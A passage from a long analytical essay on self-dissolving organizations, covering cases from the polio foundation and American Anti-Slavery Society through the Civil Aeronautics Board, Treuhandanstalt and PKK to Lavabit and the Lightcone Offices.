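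It is less clear whether the foundation chose the best new purpose. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that it had considered mental health, which she urged O'Connor to choose. She thought it "a great shame" that he picked arthritis and birth defects instead, and she did not know why he had. The foundation had always raised money with pictures of children, so birth defects suited it.

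Arthritis already had a charity, and the two organizations were soon quarreling in public. Time's *Medicine* described them as fighting over "the franchise to help the sick". The polio foundation was far richer, having raised $560 million in 20 years. By 1954, according to PBS, it was taking nearly half of all American donations to health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were each larger threats than polio. Closing the foundation might have freed some of that money for those diseases, but people might also have given less, since many gave because a volunteer came to the door.

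The change reduced the help available to polio patients. The Utah chairman had reported O'Connor's assurance that polio patients remained the foundation's primary responsibility, and had promised that his chapter would help them for as long as they needed it. Within months, the National Foundation's *NF New Patient Aid Policy* (1959) limited most help to the first two years after a patient fell ill. Children and the most severely paralyzed adults could get help for longer, but only if a doctor certified that more treatment would reduce or prevent disability or make them more independent. The policy capped payments for home attendants at $200 a month and ended them no later than two years after the illness began.

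These rules favored patients who could still improve over those who only needed someone to look after them. A man who could not move his arms or legs would need an attendant for life. *An Editorial* (1959), in Toomey Gazette, a magazine by and for people disabled by polio, thanked the public for its gifts and said its readers wanted to support themselves. Until they could, it said, many had to "plead for time".

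The change probably did more good than closing would have. Guthrie's test alone led to screening that protects children in every American state, and the fundraising network was hard to replace. But the foundation should have provided for the patients it already had before it took on two new diseases, perhaps by setting aside a fund for their long-term care.

### The abolitionists' quarrel over when to stop

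The polio foundation did not need its chapters' approval to change its purpose. The American Anti-Slavery Society, however, let its members decide whether its work was finished, and they were divided.

William Lloyd Garrison helped found the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833 and became its president in 1843. In January 1865 Congress passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, and sent it to the states for ratification. That May, with the Civil War nearly over, Garrison moved to dissolve the society at its annual meeting in New York. He thought the amendment would certainly be ratified and that an anti-slavery society made no sense in a country without slavery. Millions of people now agreed with the abolitionists, who had once stood alone, and he wanted the society's members to join these new allies in helping the freed slaves. He argued that it was absurd for a small group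 with little money to think the nation could not manage without it.

Wendell Phillips, a Boston lawyer and the society's best-known speaker, replied that the states had not yet ratified the amendment and that the society should not disband on the prediction that they would. His larger objection was that freed people without the vote would be at the mercy of their former owners. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery as a young man, agreed. He expected the old system to come back under another name, and told the meeting that slavery would not be abolished "until the black man has the ballot".

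The members rejected Garrison's motion by 118 votes to 48. He declined another term as president, and Phillips took his place. The two men had fallen out in 1864, when Garrison supported Abraham Lincoln's reelection and Phillips opposed it, so some members may have voted as much on which leader they preferred as on the arguments.

Garrison could decide alone what to do with *The Liberator*, the newspaper he had edited since 1831. He published the last issue on December 29, 1865, eleven days after the government proclaimed that the states had ratified the amendment. The paper had never had many subscribers, so he was not giving up a good income, and friends later raised about $30,000 to support him. He went on working for aid to freed people and for women's right to vote.

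Phillips and those who voted with him to continue the society disagreed with Garrison about its purpose. Robert Michels's theory does not explain their decision, since Phillips had money of his own and few of the others earned a living from the society. Its 1833 constitution supported Phillips's position, because it aimed both to abolish slavery and to remove prejudice, so that black Americans could share "an equality with the whites, of civil and religious privileges". By May 1865 abolition was nearly complete, but the removal of prejudice had barely begun.

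Events soon supported Phillips and Douglass. Before the end of 1865, Mississippi and South Carolina had passed laws, known as Black Codes, that punished freed people for leaving an employer or having no job. Congress responded with a civil rights act and two more constitutional amendments. The Fifteenth, ratified in early 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. The society had campaigned for black men's right to vote throughout those five years. It is hard to say how much difference the campaign made, since Republicans in Congress also expected black voters to support their party.

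The society dissolved in April 1870, with Phillips presiding, and he went on to campaign for workers' rights. By the standard he had set in 1865, this was too early. The Fifteenth Amendment did not prohibit literacy tests or property requirements. The Senate had considered a broader version that would have, but Phillips had urged Congress to accept a narrower text that the states were more likely to ratify. White Southerners used violence to keep black men from voting in the 1870s, and from 1890 Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to disenfranchise most of the remaining black voters.

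Phillips judged better than Garrison in 1865 whether the work against slavery was done, but he later made a similar mistake. Both men took the passage of a law as proof that they had achieved their aim, even though someone still had to enforce the law. Garrison's better argument was that the society did not have to do the remaining work itself. But another organization had to be ready to take it up, and after 1870 no national group of comparable standing did so for decades. Garrison's grandson, Oswald Garrison Villard, helped found the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1909.

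Few of the society's leaders would have been young enough to fight the poll taxes of the 1890s, so voting to continue in 1870 might only have delayed its end. The society could have recruited younger members or helped start a successor. Freedom to Marry's leaders were in a much better position to disband in 2015, because Lambda Legal and the American Civil Liberties Union already employed lawyers to enforce the new right.

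### Leaders who started again

William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer, started the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment in 1918 with the clear aim of opposing the constitutional ban on alcohol, which took effect two years later. Very rich businessmen took charge in the late 1920s, including Pierre du Pont of the DuPont chemical company and John Raskob, a former finance chief of General Motors. The states completed the repeal of Prohibition on December 5, 1933, and the association disbanded that month.

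The campaign to repeal Prohibition closed easily because its leaders did not depend on it for money or standing, and because repeal was complete on a known day. A few former members kept up a group called Repeal Associates to watch for attempts to bring Prohibition back.

In August 1934 du Pont, Raskob and several of their allies founded a new organization, the American Liberty League, to oppose President Roosevelt's New Deal. Jouett Shouse, the last president of the anti-Prohibition association, became the league's president. If they had used the old association for this instead, members who had joined to end Prohibition would have been part of a campaign against a president many of them had voted for.

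As a new organization, the league had to ask people to join again, and many declined. It had only about 125,000 members at its height. Roosevelt made it a target in his 1936 campaign and won in a landslide, and the league closed in 1940. Dissolving the first organization gave its supporters a choice that goal succession would have denied them, but its leaders could still use their money and contacts in politics.

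Jubilee 2000 set itself a deadline and closed with its goal only partly achieved. The British campaign began in 1996 and asked rich countries and international lenders to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest countries by the end of 2000. In May 1998, about 70,000 supporters formed a human chain around a summit of world leaders in Birmingham. The campaign and its partners abroad collected about 24 million signatures. At their 1999 summit in Cologne, the leaders promised debt relief worth up to $100 billion.

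The deadline helped Jubilee 2000 recruit churches, unions and aid charities, which could put other work aside for a few years more easily than commit to a permanent cause. It also gave politicians a date to act by. The British campaign still closed on schedule at the end of 2000, although only 22 countries had qualified for relief under the lenders' main program and most of them would have to wait years for the full amount.

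Jubilee 2000's supporters then divided the remaining work. Some campaigned as Drop the Debt until the next summer's summit in Genoa, and others formed the Jubilee Debt Campaign, now called Debt Justice. Ann Pettifor, who had directed the campaign, continued her research on debt at a London think tank. In 2002 other former staff founded DATA with the singer Bono to lobby for debt relief and aid to Africa.

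The lenders agreed to cancel much more debt in 2005, partly under pressure from these successors and a new coalition of charities. The work survived the closure, although the coalition had to rebuild some of the public support that Jubilee 2000 had let go. The deadline in the campaign's name had helped recruit people, but in 1996 the organizers could not have known how long the lenders would take. They closed the campaign when they had promised to, so people who thought cancelling the debt mattered more than keeping to the date had to start again.

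### Dissolution as part of a negotiation

The campaigns above closed without asking their opponents for anything in return. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), by contrast, announced its dissolution in May 2025 as part of a peace process with Turkey. It had fought the Turkish state since 1984 in a conflict that has killed more than 40,000 people, and Turkey, the United States and the European Union classify it as a terrorist organization. Its founder, Abdullah Öcalan, who has been in a Turkish prison since 1999, had called on it that February to end the armed struggle.

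The PKK declared that it had completed its historic mission, by which it meant forcing Turkey to acknowledge the Kurds as a people. It had originally sought an independent Kurdish state but had given up that aim long before. It had also lost much of its ability to fight inside Turkey. The PKK was therefore claiming success while changing its methods under pressure, so the case only partly fits the definition of self-dissolution.

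When a campaign group announces that it has dissolved, it loses most of its influence at once because its donors and staff leave. An armed group that does the same keeps its influence for as long as it keeps its weapons. The PKK said in October 2025 that it was withdrawing its fighters from Turkey, but many remained in the mountains of northern Iraq.

In August 2026 the Turkish parliament voted 468 to 88 for a law on disarming and reintegrating PKK members. The law lets lower-ranking members who took no part in killings or other serious crimes return home, but excludes Öcalan and the PKK's senior leaders (Xinhua, *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament*, 2026).

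None of this relief applies until security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and surrendered all its weapons and ammunition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). The National Security Council must then confirm the finding. Only then will prosecutors defer eligible cases, for five or ten years depending on the seriousness of the offense. That month, officials began setting up working groups to verify the disarmament, Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s Kurdish peace process moves to implementation* (2026) reported.

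Each side has asked the other to take the greater risk first. In September Cemil Bayik, one of the PKK's leaders, complained that the law did not clearly link disarmament to a move into democratic politics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*. Fighters who hand over their weapons cannot easily get them back if Turkey breaks its word. If Turkey acted first, it would be giving legal protection to members of a group that might still be able to fight.

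Excluding the leaders makes the problem worse. In the formula *w × H > B*, the law reduces *B*, the gain from continuing, for ordinary members who want to go home. It reduces *B* much less for the senior commanders, who must order the disarmament and would still face prosecution afterward. Turkey understandably excludes people it holds responsible for thousands of deaths, but a settlement that offers an organization's leaders nothing gives them little reason to finish closing it.

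On October 8 the PKK's leadership said its last fighters had left Turkey. The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026) pointed out that nobody had independently verified how many fighters and weapons remained, and that leaving the country was not the same as disarming. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament to form panel to monitor PKK disarmament*, the speaker of parliament, Numan Kurtulmuş, announced a committee later that month to monitor the disarmament and dissolution, and said foreign monitors were not needed. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, an international commission confirmed in 2005 that the Irish Republican Army had put its weapons beyond use, so neither side had to rely only on the other's account.

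The PKK left another 14 positions in northern Iraq on November 18, according to Turkish security officials cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *PKK evacuates additional positions in northern Iraq*. The officials said the army would destroy the caves there, which would make that part of the withdrawal difficult to reverse, but they described disarmament as still under way. Eighteen months after the PKK announced its dissolution, it still had leaders who could order its fighters to move.

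## Public bodies built or persuaded to end

The PKK's leaders could announce its dissolution themselves, but the staff of a public body usually have to ask a legislature to end it, as some of America's airline regulators did in the 1970s. A government that wants a body to end can also give it a finite task, or appoint members who have promised to vote to close it.

### The airline regulators who changed their minds

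From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. The airlines were the main lobbyists for creating it, according to the Cato Institute's *Deregulating the Airlines*. The board let the 16 existing airlines keep their routes, and over nearly four decades it turned down almost a hundred petitions from companies that wanted to compete with them.

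By the 1970s, economists had good evidence that passengers were paying for this. In 1965 the law professor Michael Levine showed that flights within California, which the board did not regulate, cost about half as much as interstate flights of similar length. A 1974 study found that even the airlines gained little. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed by flying more often, which left planes emptier and used up the profits.

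Some of the board's own staff came to agree with the economists. The Hoover Institution describes how J. Michael Roach, a lawyer, had to write the board's justification for awarding a route. His superiors told him only which airline had won, so he made up the reasons, and the board did not change a word.

John Robson, who became chairman in 1975 under President Gerald Ford, said later that he had arrived without many views on airline policy. That spring he proposed an experiment to let airlines start and stop services more freely. In July a staff group under Roy Pulsifer, a senior official at the board, recommended that Congress remove the limits on routes and fares within three to five years. Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist whom President Jimmy Carter made chairman in 1977, also arrived uncommitted to deregulation. He decided in favor of it after reading the research and watching the board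 at work.

In terms of the formula *w × H > B*, these officials had unusually little to gain by protecting the board. Robson thought that a person seldom gets to change anything significant, and he could make his name by loosening the rules but hardly by administering them. The ordinary staff were civil servants. Libgober (2023) found that abolishing a US government agency does not make its employees more likely to leave their jobs soon afterward, and rarely reduces their pay much. Libgober finds this potentially troubling because employees of a badly run agency face few consequences, but it also gives them less reason to fight a closure.

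The airlines and their unions fought deregulation. Their opposition weakened in 1975, when United, the largest airline, came out in favor because the Civil Aeronautics Board had given it almost no new routes in eight years.

### How the board's powers lapsed

The law professor Stephen Breyer had meanwhile organized hearings on airline regulation for Senator Edward Kennedy. The only witnesses who defended the system came from the industry and the board, which had not yet changed its position. Senator Howard Cannon introduced a deregulation bill in February 1978, and Carter signed it on October 24, according to the Library of Congress (2022). Carter had said the bill would take decisions away from "five regulators and 800 Government bureaucrats" and return them to the people who ran the airlines.

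The U.S. Congress's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* reduced the board's powers before removing them. Airlines could immediately cut fares to as little as half the standard level, unless the board found that they were trying to drive out a competitor. From July 1979, they could also charge up to 5 percent above the standard level on most routes. The board's main power over domestic routes was to expire on December 31, 1981, and its power over domestic fares on January 1, 1983. The board itself was to end on January 1, 1985.

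Congress also assigned much of the remaining work to other agencies. The Department of Transportation would take over international aviation and the subsidies for flights to small towns. The Postal Service would negotiate its own rates for carrying mail, and the Justice Department would review agreements between airlines.

The act required the board to report by January 1984 on whether it should continue in the public interest. Agencies reviewed under the state sunset laws still had all their powers, but by 1984 the CAB had already lost its power to keep competitors out and fares up. Because these powers expired early, the board lost its strongest defenders, the airlines, before the final expiry date. The airlines were by then pressing for its quick abolition because they feared that a surviving board might start regulating them again.

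### The duties nobody had listed

The Civil Aeronautics Board began preparing for its closure in October 1979, when it set up six task forces. Five were to arrange the transfer of duties to other agencies, and the sixth was to wind up the work on routes and fares. GAO's *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the task forces were concentrating on moving staff. The leader of the task force on consumer protection said it was identifying the people who did that work rather than the protections another agency should take over.

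Passengers could have lost some of those protections by accident. When an airline sold too many seats, for example, the board made it compensate the people it left behind. But that requirement depended on documents that airlines had to file with the board, and the board's power to require them was due to expire in January 1983. The Federal Trade Commission was the obvious agency to take over consumer protection, but the law barred it from regulating airlines.

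The board sent Congress a plan for these duties in May 1981. That year the board and the Department of Transportation each had a bill introduced to close the board before 1985, but Congress passed neither. The Reagan administration hoped to close it as early as the fall of 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Congress shows no signs of wanting to rescue the no-smoking section*.

In 1983 the board still received more than 8,000 complaints from passengers. The following June, GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) warned that some rules would lapse when the board closed, while others might survive with no agency able to enforce them. Congress settled the matter on October 4, less than three months before the board was due to close. Its *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* (1984) transferred all duties not assigned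 elsewhere to the Department of Transportation, along with the staff, records and money.

The fixed date created this problem and then helped to solve it. In 1978, Congress decided that the board would end, but not what should happen to all its work. The deadline meant Congress could put off that question for only six years.

### How far the board chose its own end

In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) ask why regulators took the initiative in deregulation, and why Congress went further than the regulators had. Political scientists had expected regulators, regulated companies and members of Congress to protect existing regulation together.

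The board chose to loosen its own rules before the law required it to, and its staff proposed ending the controls that took up most of its time. But even without those controls, the board would still have had subsidies to pay and passengers to protect. Congress decided to abolish the board as well, and set the date. The board accepted the decision and in 1981 tried to bring the date forward.

Presidents appointed Robson and Kahn, so even the board's share of the choice was partly the White House's. Under the old law, a later chairman could have tightened the rules again, but the 1978 act prevented that. So willing leaders were probably necessary to start the process, but the legal deadline finished it.

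It is harder to say whether closing the board served its founding purpose. Congress had created it to regulate competition and encourage aviation, then told it in the 1978 act to rely as much as possible on "competitive market forces", so the board was carrying out a purpose that Congress had rewritten. Closing it served the original purpose if that was good air service for the public, but abandoned it if the purpose was to protect established airlines from newcomers.

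The early results were mixed. Eschwege (1981), in *The Changing Airline Industry*, told Congress that fares had risen 37 percent from 1978 through 1980, about as much as consumer prices, while the airlines' costs had risen 60 percent. Before deregulation, fares had risen more slowly than consumer prices, but the jump in fuel costs makes the two periods hard to compare. In the ten years before the act, 137 communities lost all service from the airlines the board had certified. In the first years after it, only two did, both temporarily and with their consent. However, flights between small communities fell markedly. Eschwege thought it was too soon to judge the results.

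### A body that sells what it owns

Unlike the CAB, which could have gone on awarding routes forever, the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) had a finite task. Congress created it in August 1989, after hundreds of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for houses, had become insolvent. The RTC closed them, paid their depositors or transferred their accounts, and sold their loans and property, so its remaining work shrank with each sale.

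That holds only if new work stops arriving. Bankers' Hotline's *The RTC Becomes Extinct* (1995) explained that a separate insurance fund became responsible for any new thrift failure from July 1, 1995. After that date, the RTC only had to finish with the thrifts it already had.

The 1989 law set December 31, 1996, as the RTC's last day. In December 1993 Congress moved the date up by a year, and the RTC closed on December 31, 1995. Several foundations, by contrast, postponed their planned endings when money or work took longer than they expected. Congress could be stricter with the RTC because it controlled both the date and the money. It may also have been impatient with the RTC's record of poor internal controls and badly run contracts.

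*Resolution Trust Corporation* (Lawson 2020) counts 747 failed thrifts, whose assets had a book value of $455 billion. The RTC recovered roughly 87 percent of that value, and taxpayers lost an estimated $87.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* reports that some estimates that include indirect costs put the operation's total cost at about $150 billion.

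When the RTC closed, it passed $7.7 billion in unsold assets to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a permanent agency that insures bank deposits. This was less than 2 percent of the assets the RTC had handled. GAO's *Cleanup of the Thrift Industry* (1995) described a joint task force already working on the transfer of assets, staff and operations.

Permanent RTC employees had rights to jobs at the FDIC whether the RTC released them on the closing date or earlier, so they had less reason to prolong the work. AVI CHAI used pensions to similar effect, but it had to pay for them out of its own funds, while the RTC could rely on a larger agency that was staying open.

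Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) to clear up the savings and loan crisis and then stop, so closing it served its founding purpose. Closing was reasonable because the RTC's portfolio was shrinking, and practical because the FDIC could take over the remaining assets. The legal deadline mattered most at the end, when the RTC had mainly hard-to-sell assets left and could otherwise have spent years on them.

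### Germany's Treuhandanstalt

East Germany's last Communist-led government set up the Treuhandanstalt, or trusteeship agency, in March 1990 to look after state property, which made up most of the economy. In June the country's first freely elected parliament made privatizing that property the agency's main task.

The agency took over some 8,500 companies with four million employees that summer, according to DW. After German unification in October, it answered to the federal finance ministry. Its 15 regional branches sold the small and medium-sized firms, and each branch closed when it finished. The Halle branch completed its work in September 1992, two years before the agency as a whole, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Halle Branch of the Treuhandanstalt [Trusteeship Agency] Completes its Work*.

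In 1991 far-left terrorists murdered the agency's president, Detlev Karsten Rohwedder. His deputy, Birgit Breuel, succeeded him. She was less cautious and wanted to privatize as quickly as possible. By the end of 1994 the agency had sold more than 15,000 firms or parts of firms, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Closing the Treuhandanstalt [Trusteeship Agency]*. Only about 66,000 people still worked for it or for companies it owned. On December 30 Breuel unscrewed the sign from its Berlin headquarters.

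On January 1, 1995, the Treuhandanstalt became the Federal Agency for Special Tasks Related to Unification (BvS), although Breuel said it had made itself superfluous in the shortest possible time. The BvS managed the sales contracts, many of which the buyers wanted to renegotiate, and handled the remaining sales and liquidations. Some of the old staff stayed on. DW reported years later that the BvS was still managing 1,450 of the roughly 44,700 contracts the Treuhandanstalt had signed, as well as contaminated waste sites.

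On a strict view, then, the Treuhandanstalt changed its name and carried on with a smaller job. The change still mattered because it no longer owned a large part of the country's industry. It also left more to do than the RTC did, because a seller usually has no more work after selling a loan, but has to monitor a factory for years if the buyer has promised to keep a thousand workers.

The agency achieved the purpose that parliament gave it in June 1990, and it ended mainly because its assets were running out. It failed at its March 1990 purpose of looking after state property, because it got rid of that property. Many East Germans judged it by whether they still had jobs, and on that measure it did badly.

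### Whether the deadlines led to hasty sales

A body with a closing date has a reason to sell quickly, even at a poor price, because its leaders will be praised for finishing and others will deal with the consequences. Critics accused both the RTC and the Treuhandanstalt of selling too cheaply. Eisenhammer, writing as the Treuhandanstalt closed, described its "pre-ordained demise" and the casualties of its sell-off of the East.

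The Treuhandanstalt took in about 67 billion marks from sales but finished with a deficit of 256.4 billion, according to German History in Documents and Images. The government had expected the sales to pay for privatization. One in three companies closed, and on average seven in ten employees lost their jobs, according to Orte der Einheit.

These figures don't show how much of the loss came from haste. East German factories needed large workforces to produce relatively little, and one of the agency's managers said people should direct their anger at the old regime's economic policy. Keeping a loss-making factory also cost money every month. A slower agency might have found better buyers for some firms but paid years of wages at others that would have closed anyway.

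The contracts are clearer evidence of haste. Buyers promised to invest 211 billion marks and provide 1.5 million jobs, but the early contracts had no penalties for breaking these promises. Breuel estimated in 1992 that 20 to 30 percent of the promised jobs had never appeared. Negotiating a penalty takes far less time than rebuilding a factory, so the agency could have asked for one and still sold quickly. Some buyers would presumably have offered less money or walked away, but the agency would have learned which buyers intended to keep their promises.

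The RTC's critics accused it of dumping assets at some times and of selling too slowly at others. Both complaints can be fair, because waiting for a higher price costs money. Suppose a building would sell for $70,000 now or $80,000 in two years, and the government pays 7 percent a year to borrow. The later price is worth 80,000 ÷ 1.07², or about $70,000, today, so the government gains nothing by waiting and must also pay for repairs and guards in the meantime.

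The RTC found ways to sell quickly without giving up every later gain. It kept a share in some assets by owning them jointly with private investors, and it issued securities backed by commercial mortgages. It also did not have to sell everything by its last day. Six months before it closed, it had about $20 billion in assets, mostly hard to sell. It disposed of more than half and transferred the rest to its successor, the FDIC. Without a successor, it would have had to accept almost any offer in its final weeks or ask Congress for more time.

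### New Zealand's suicide squad

In all these cases a legislature set the terms on which another body would end. In New Zealand that body was one of the legislature's two chambers, and it could block a bill to abolish it.

The Legislative Council, the upper house of New Zealand's Parliament, first met in 1854. Its members were appointed for life and were meant to stop the elected lower house from passing laws too quickly. In the 1890s the council resisted a Liberal government's laws, and the government tried to add its own supporters to the council. The Governor refused to appoint them until Britain ruled in the government's favor. After that, according to the New Zealand Parliament (2020), the council was powerless, since any government could add enough members to outvote its opponents. Members then served renewable seven-year terms, and governments used the seats mainly to reward loyal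 politicians.

Sidney Holland, who led the opposition National Party, introduced a bill to abolish the council in August 1947. The lower house defeated it, partly because New Zealand could not yet make this constitutional change without Britain. Parliament removed that obstacle in November. National then won the 1949 election on a platform that included abolition, and Holland became prime minister.

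Holland still needed the council's consent. In June 1950 it had 25 members, 17 from the Labour Party and seven from National, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Upper House* (1950). Labour preferred reform to abolition (RNZ, 2019), so Holland filled the empty seats with people who had all promised to vote for abolition. New Zealanders called them the suicide squad. NZHistory counts 29, though other accounts say 25. The council passed the bill, sat for the last time on December 1, 1950, and ceased to exist a month later.

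The method works by choosing people who have already decided to end the body, instead of persuading those in office. The newcomers had little to lose because they had only just taken their seats, and they had only a few months to grow attached to them. A foundation's trustees, by contrast, may have to spend decades holding to a promise to close it.

The number of appointments made the promise easier to keep. If every Labour member opposed the bill and every National member supported it, about a dozen new votes would have been enough to pass it. Holland appointed at least twice as many. With 25 appointees, the lower count, the bill would still have passed even if six had broken their word and voted with Labour. A member who changed sides alone would have angered the party and still lost the seat.

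However, someone must have the power to appoint a majority, and that person may not share the body's purpose. Holland's appointees fulfilled his promise to voters rather than the council's original purpose of slowing the government down. New Zealand has had a single house of Parliament ever since, so no other chamber took over that work. The council had hardly done it for half a century, which helps explain why few people came to watch its last sitting. But Labour's reform might have revived the council's purpose, whereas abolition gave up on it.

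The council voted to end itself, but only after its opponents had chosen most of the members who voted, so this was closer to abolition than to self-dissolution. A founder could use the same method in an organization's own interest by appointing directors who agree to close it under stated conditions. John M. Olin did something similar with his foundation's trustees.

Members who have promised their votes are also less free to respond to new evidence. Robson and Kahn, who had promised nothing, could have concluded that the airlines still needed a regulator, but the suicide squad could not have decided to save the council without breaking their word. This did little harm in 1950, because New Zealanders had been arguing about the council for years and the vote was only months away. It would do more harm if the case for closing depended on facts that nobody could know when the members took office.

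## Organizations that closed because they could no longer serve their purpose

When a campaign wins, its leaders can point to a court ruling or a new law to show that it is time to stop. Leaders who come to believe that their organization can no longer serve its purpose, or now works against it, have to rely on their own judgment, and colleagues who know the same facts often disagree. If they close, they admit that some of the work donors paid for did no good, or did harm. They also imply that anyone who carries on with similar work is making a mistake. John M. Olin feared that later trustees would drift from his views, so he decided in advance that his foundation's money would run out, and the trustees did not have to argue about whether to close.

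Few closures of this kind are well documented. Of six recent endings with a detailed public history, only one involved an owner closing a whole organization over a conflict with its purpose, and he later reopened it. In three others, a surviving organization ended one of its services or programs. The fifth was a charity that closed because its funding was failing, and the sixth was a research institute that a university closed. The six are also a biased sample, because people who stop on principle tend to publish their reasons, while boards that have similar doubts and carry on seldom do, so the cases can show how doubts lead to a closure but not how often this happens.

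### An email company that could not keep its promise

Lavabit was a private email service that Ladar Levison had run from Dallas for nearly ten years. It encrypted paying customers' stored messages so that, in theory, nobody else could read them. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Lavabit did not keep a copy of the passphrase that unlocked a customer's messages.

On August 8, 2013, Levison announced that he had shut down the email service Lavabit rather than "become complicit in crimes against the American people". He wrote that he could not legally say what had happened. Satter noted in *Email service linked to Edward Snowden shuts down* (2013) that Snowden, who had just revealed the extent of American surveillance, had reportedly used the service.

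Judge Agee's 2014 opinion for a federal appeals court, *In re*, later described the dispute. On June 28 the government obtained an order to record metadata from one customer's account, such as who wrote to whom and when, but not the contents of any message. Levison told FBI agents the same day that he did not intend to comply. The customer's name was withheld from the opinion, but in 2016 officials released court papers without blacking out an email address, which revealed that the customer was Snowden.

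The order concerned one person, but Lavabit's design made it hard to limit the effects to that person. Lavabit encrypted stored mail and all traffic between customers and its servers, including passwords. It protected the traffic of more than 400,000 users with only five key pairs, one for each type of email connection. Anyone who held the private keys could read every customer's traffic.

In July Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and hand it over when the 60-day order ended, or sooner if his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and would have had no way to check his work. He then let the FBI install its recording device, which was useless without the keys. On August 1 a judge ordered him to hand them over by the next afternoon. He supplied them as an 11-page printout in tiny, largely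 illegible type. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. On August 7 Levison delivered a disk with usable keys and closed Lavabit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The court record shows that Levison complied with the government's demands, under threat of growing fines, and then closed Lavabit. The Guardian's *Lavabit email service abruptly shut down citing government interference* (2013) had called it the first company known to have closed rather than comply with government surveillance. Closing still protected his customers to some extent, because the keys could reveal nothing new once mail stopped passing through the system. The keys might still have unlocked any traffic recorded earlier.

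Levison believed Lavabit could not present itself as a secure service after giving up its private keys, according to ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key, In Re*. That gave him an unusually clear reason to close, since he knew the day his company could no longer keep its central promise. His claim about crimes was more disputable, because the judge considered the demand narrow and thought it reasonable to expect the government not to collect other customers' data, even though the keys would let it.

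### Why a sole owner could act within days

The courts treated Levison and Lavabit as "one and the same". He didn't need a board or shareholder vote to close the company, and he had no investors who could undo his decision. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, helped reverse its board's dismissal of the chief executive in 2023. Levison also gave up less by closing than he would have a few weeks earlier, because Lavabit was worth much less to him once it could no longer honestly sell privacy.

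Levison shut down the service so quickly that his customers lost access to their email without warning. Techdirt's *Another Secure Email Service Shuts Down To Avoid Having To Do So* defended the lack of notice, arguing that if he had given even a day's warning, the government would probably have obtained an order to preserve the data. That October he briefly reopened the system so that people could retrieve their mail.

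A sole owner also has nobody to correct his mistakes. Levison appeared without a lawyer at a hearing in July and objected in a single sentence to handing over the keys. When he appealed, his lawyers argued that the surveillance law did not let the government demand the keys. The appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014 without deciding that question because, as Just Security explained, he had not properly raised it before the first judge. A company with a board and a permanent lawyer would have moved more slowly, but it might have obtained a ruling that other email providers could use.

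In January 2017, Levison relaunched Lavabit with a new design. His closing statement had described the closure as a suspension of operations. An owner who expects to be able to restart has less to lose by stopping, and software is much easier to restart than a laboratory whose staff have gone to competitors.

### Silent Circle acts before any demand

Hours after Levison's announcement, another company, Silent Circle, ended its encrypted email service, Silent Mail, although it had received no subpoena or warrant. Engadget's *Silent Circle follows Lavabit's example, shuts down its secure email service* (2013) reported that Silent Circle's chief executive, Michael Janke, expected the government to approach the company because of the service's well-known users.

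The company also had a technical reason. Its technology chief, Jon Callas, argued that the standard methods of sending email leak too much information about the people using them. Tom's Guide's *Silent Circle Follows Lavabit, Shuts Down Secure Email Service* quotes his statement that email sent that way "cannot be secure". That was already true when Silent Circle launched the service, so Lavabit's closure seems to have made the company consider the problem more urgent.

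Silent Circle had considered phasing out its encrypted e-mail service or keeping it for existing customers, but it destroyed the servers without notice, according to Scientific American's *Silent Circle follows Lavabit in shuttering encrypted e-mail*. "Gone. Can't get it back. Nobody can," the company said. It was free to do this because no court had ordered it to preserve any data. Destroying the same data after such an order could have been a crime.

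An organization may therefore be able to protect its purpose by closing only if it acts before the threat arrives. But it then acts on a forecast, and nobody can know afterward whether the demand would have come. Silent Circle could survive a wrong forecast because it kept selling its encrypted phone, text and video services, which it considered safer. It called the closure a "business decision."

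### Doubts about the Lightcone Offices

Unlike Levison, who was reacting to a court order, the people who ran the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley had only a growing suspicion that they were helping the wrong people. Lightcone, which also runs the online forum LessWrong, opened the offices in August 2021 for people working on AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices in all, and three organizations had their main office there. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

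In January 2023 the organizers told users that the offices would close on March 24. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), published later, contains their messages explaining why. Oliver Habryka argued that the offices were worth running only if the people they supported were, on the whole, making the world better. He had doubted this for some time, and he trusted those people even less after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, one of the movement's largest donors, had defrauded his customers.

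Habryka also thought that people concerned about AI's dangers had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their warnings had mostly made others eager to build powerful AI first. He suspected that research on training models with human feedback, which many people regarded as safety work, had made AI products easier to sell and so attracted investment. If he was right, an office that helped the field grow might be making the danger worse.

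He wrote that harm from the offices was likely enough that he could not justify the money and effort, though he did not claim to be certain. He also gave a reason to distrust his own judgment. He felt alienated as his social circle became more professional, and he observed that people in that position often invent "fancy rationalizations" for preferring things as they were.

Ben Pace's reasons were partly practical. Running a second site took up the team's time, and he saw few collaborations between people who had not already worked together. He had also been admitting people because the movement respected them, even when he did not think they had done great work. Lightcone could reasonably have closed the offices for these reasons even if the field was doing good, so fear of causing harm was only part of the explanation.

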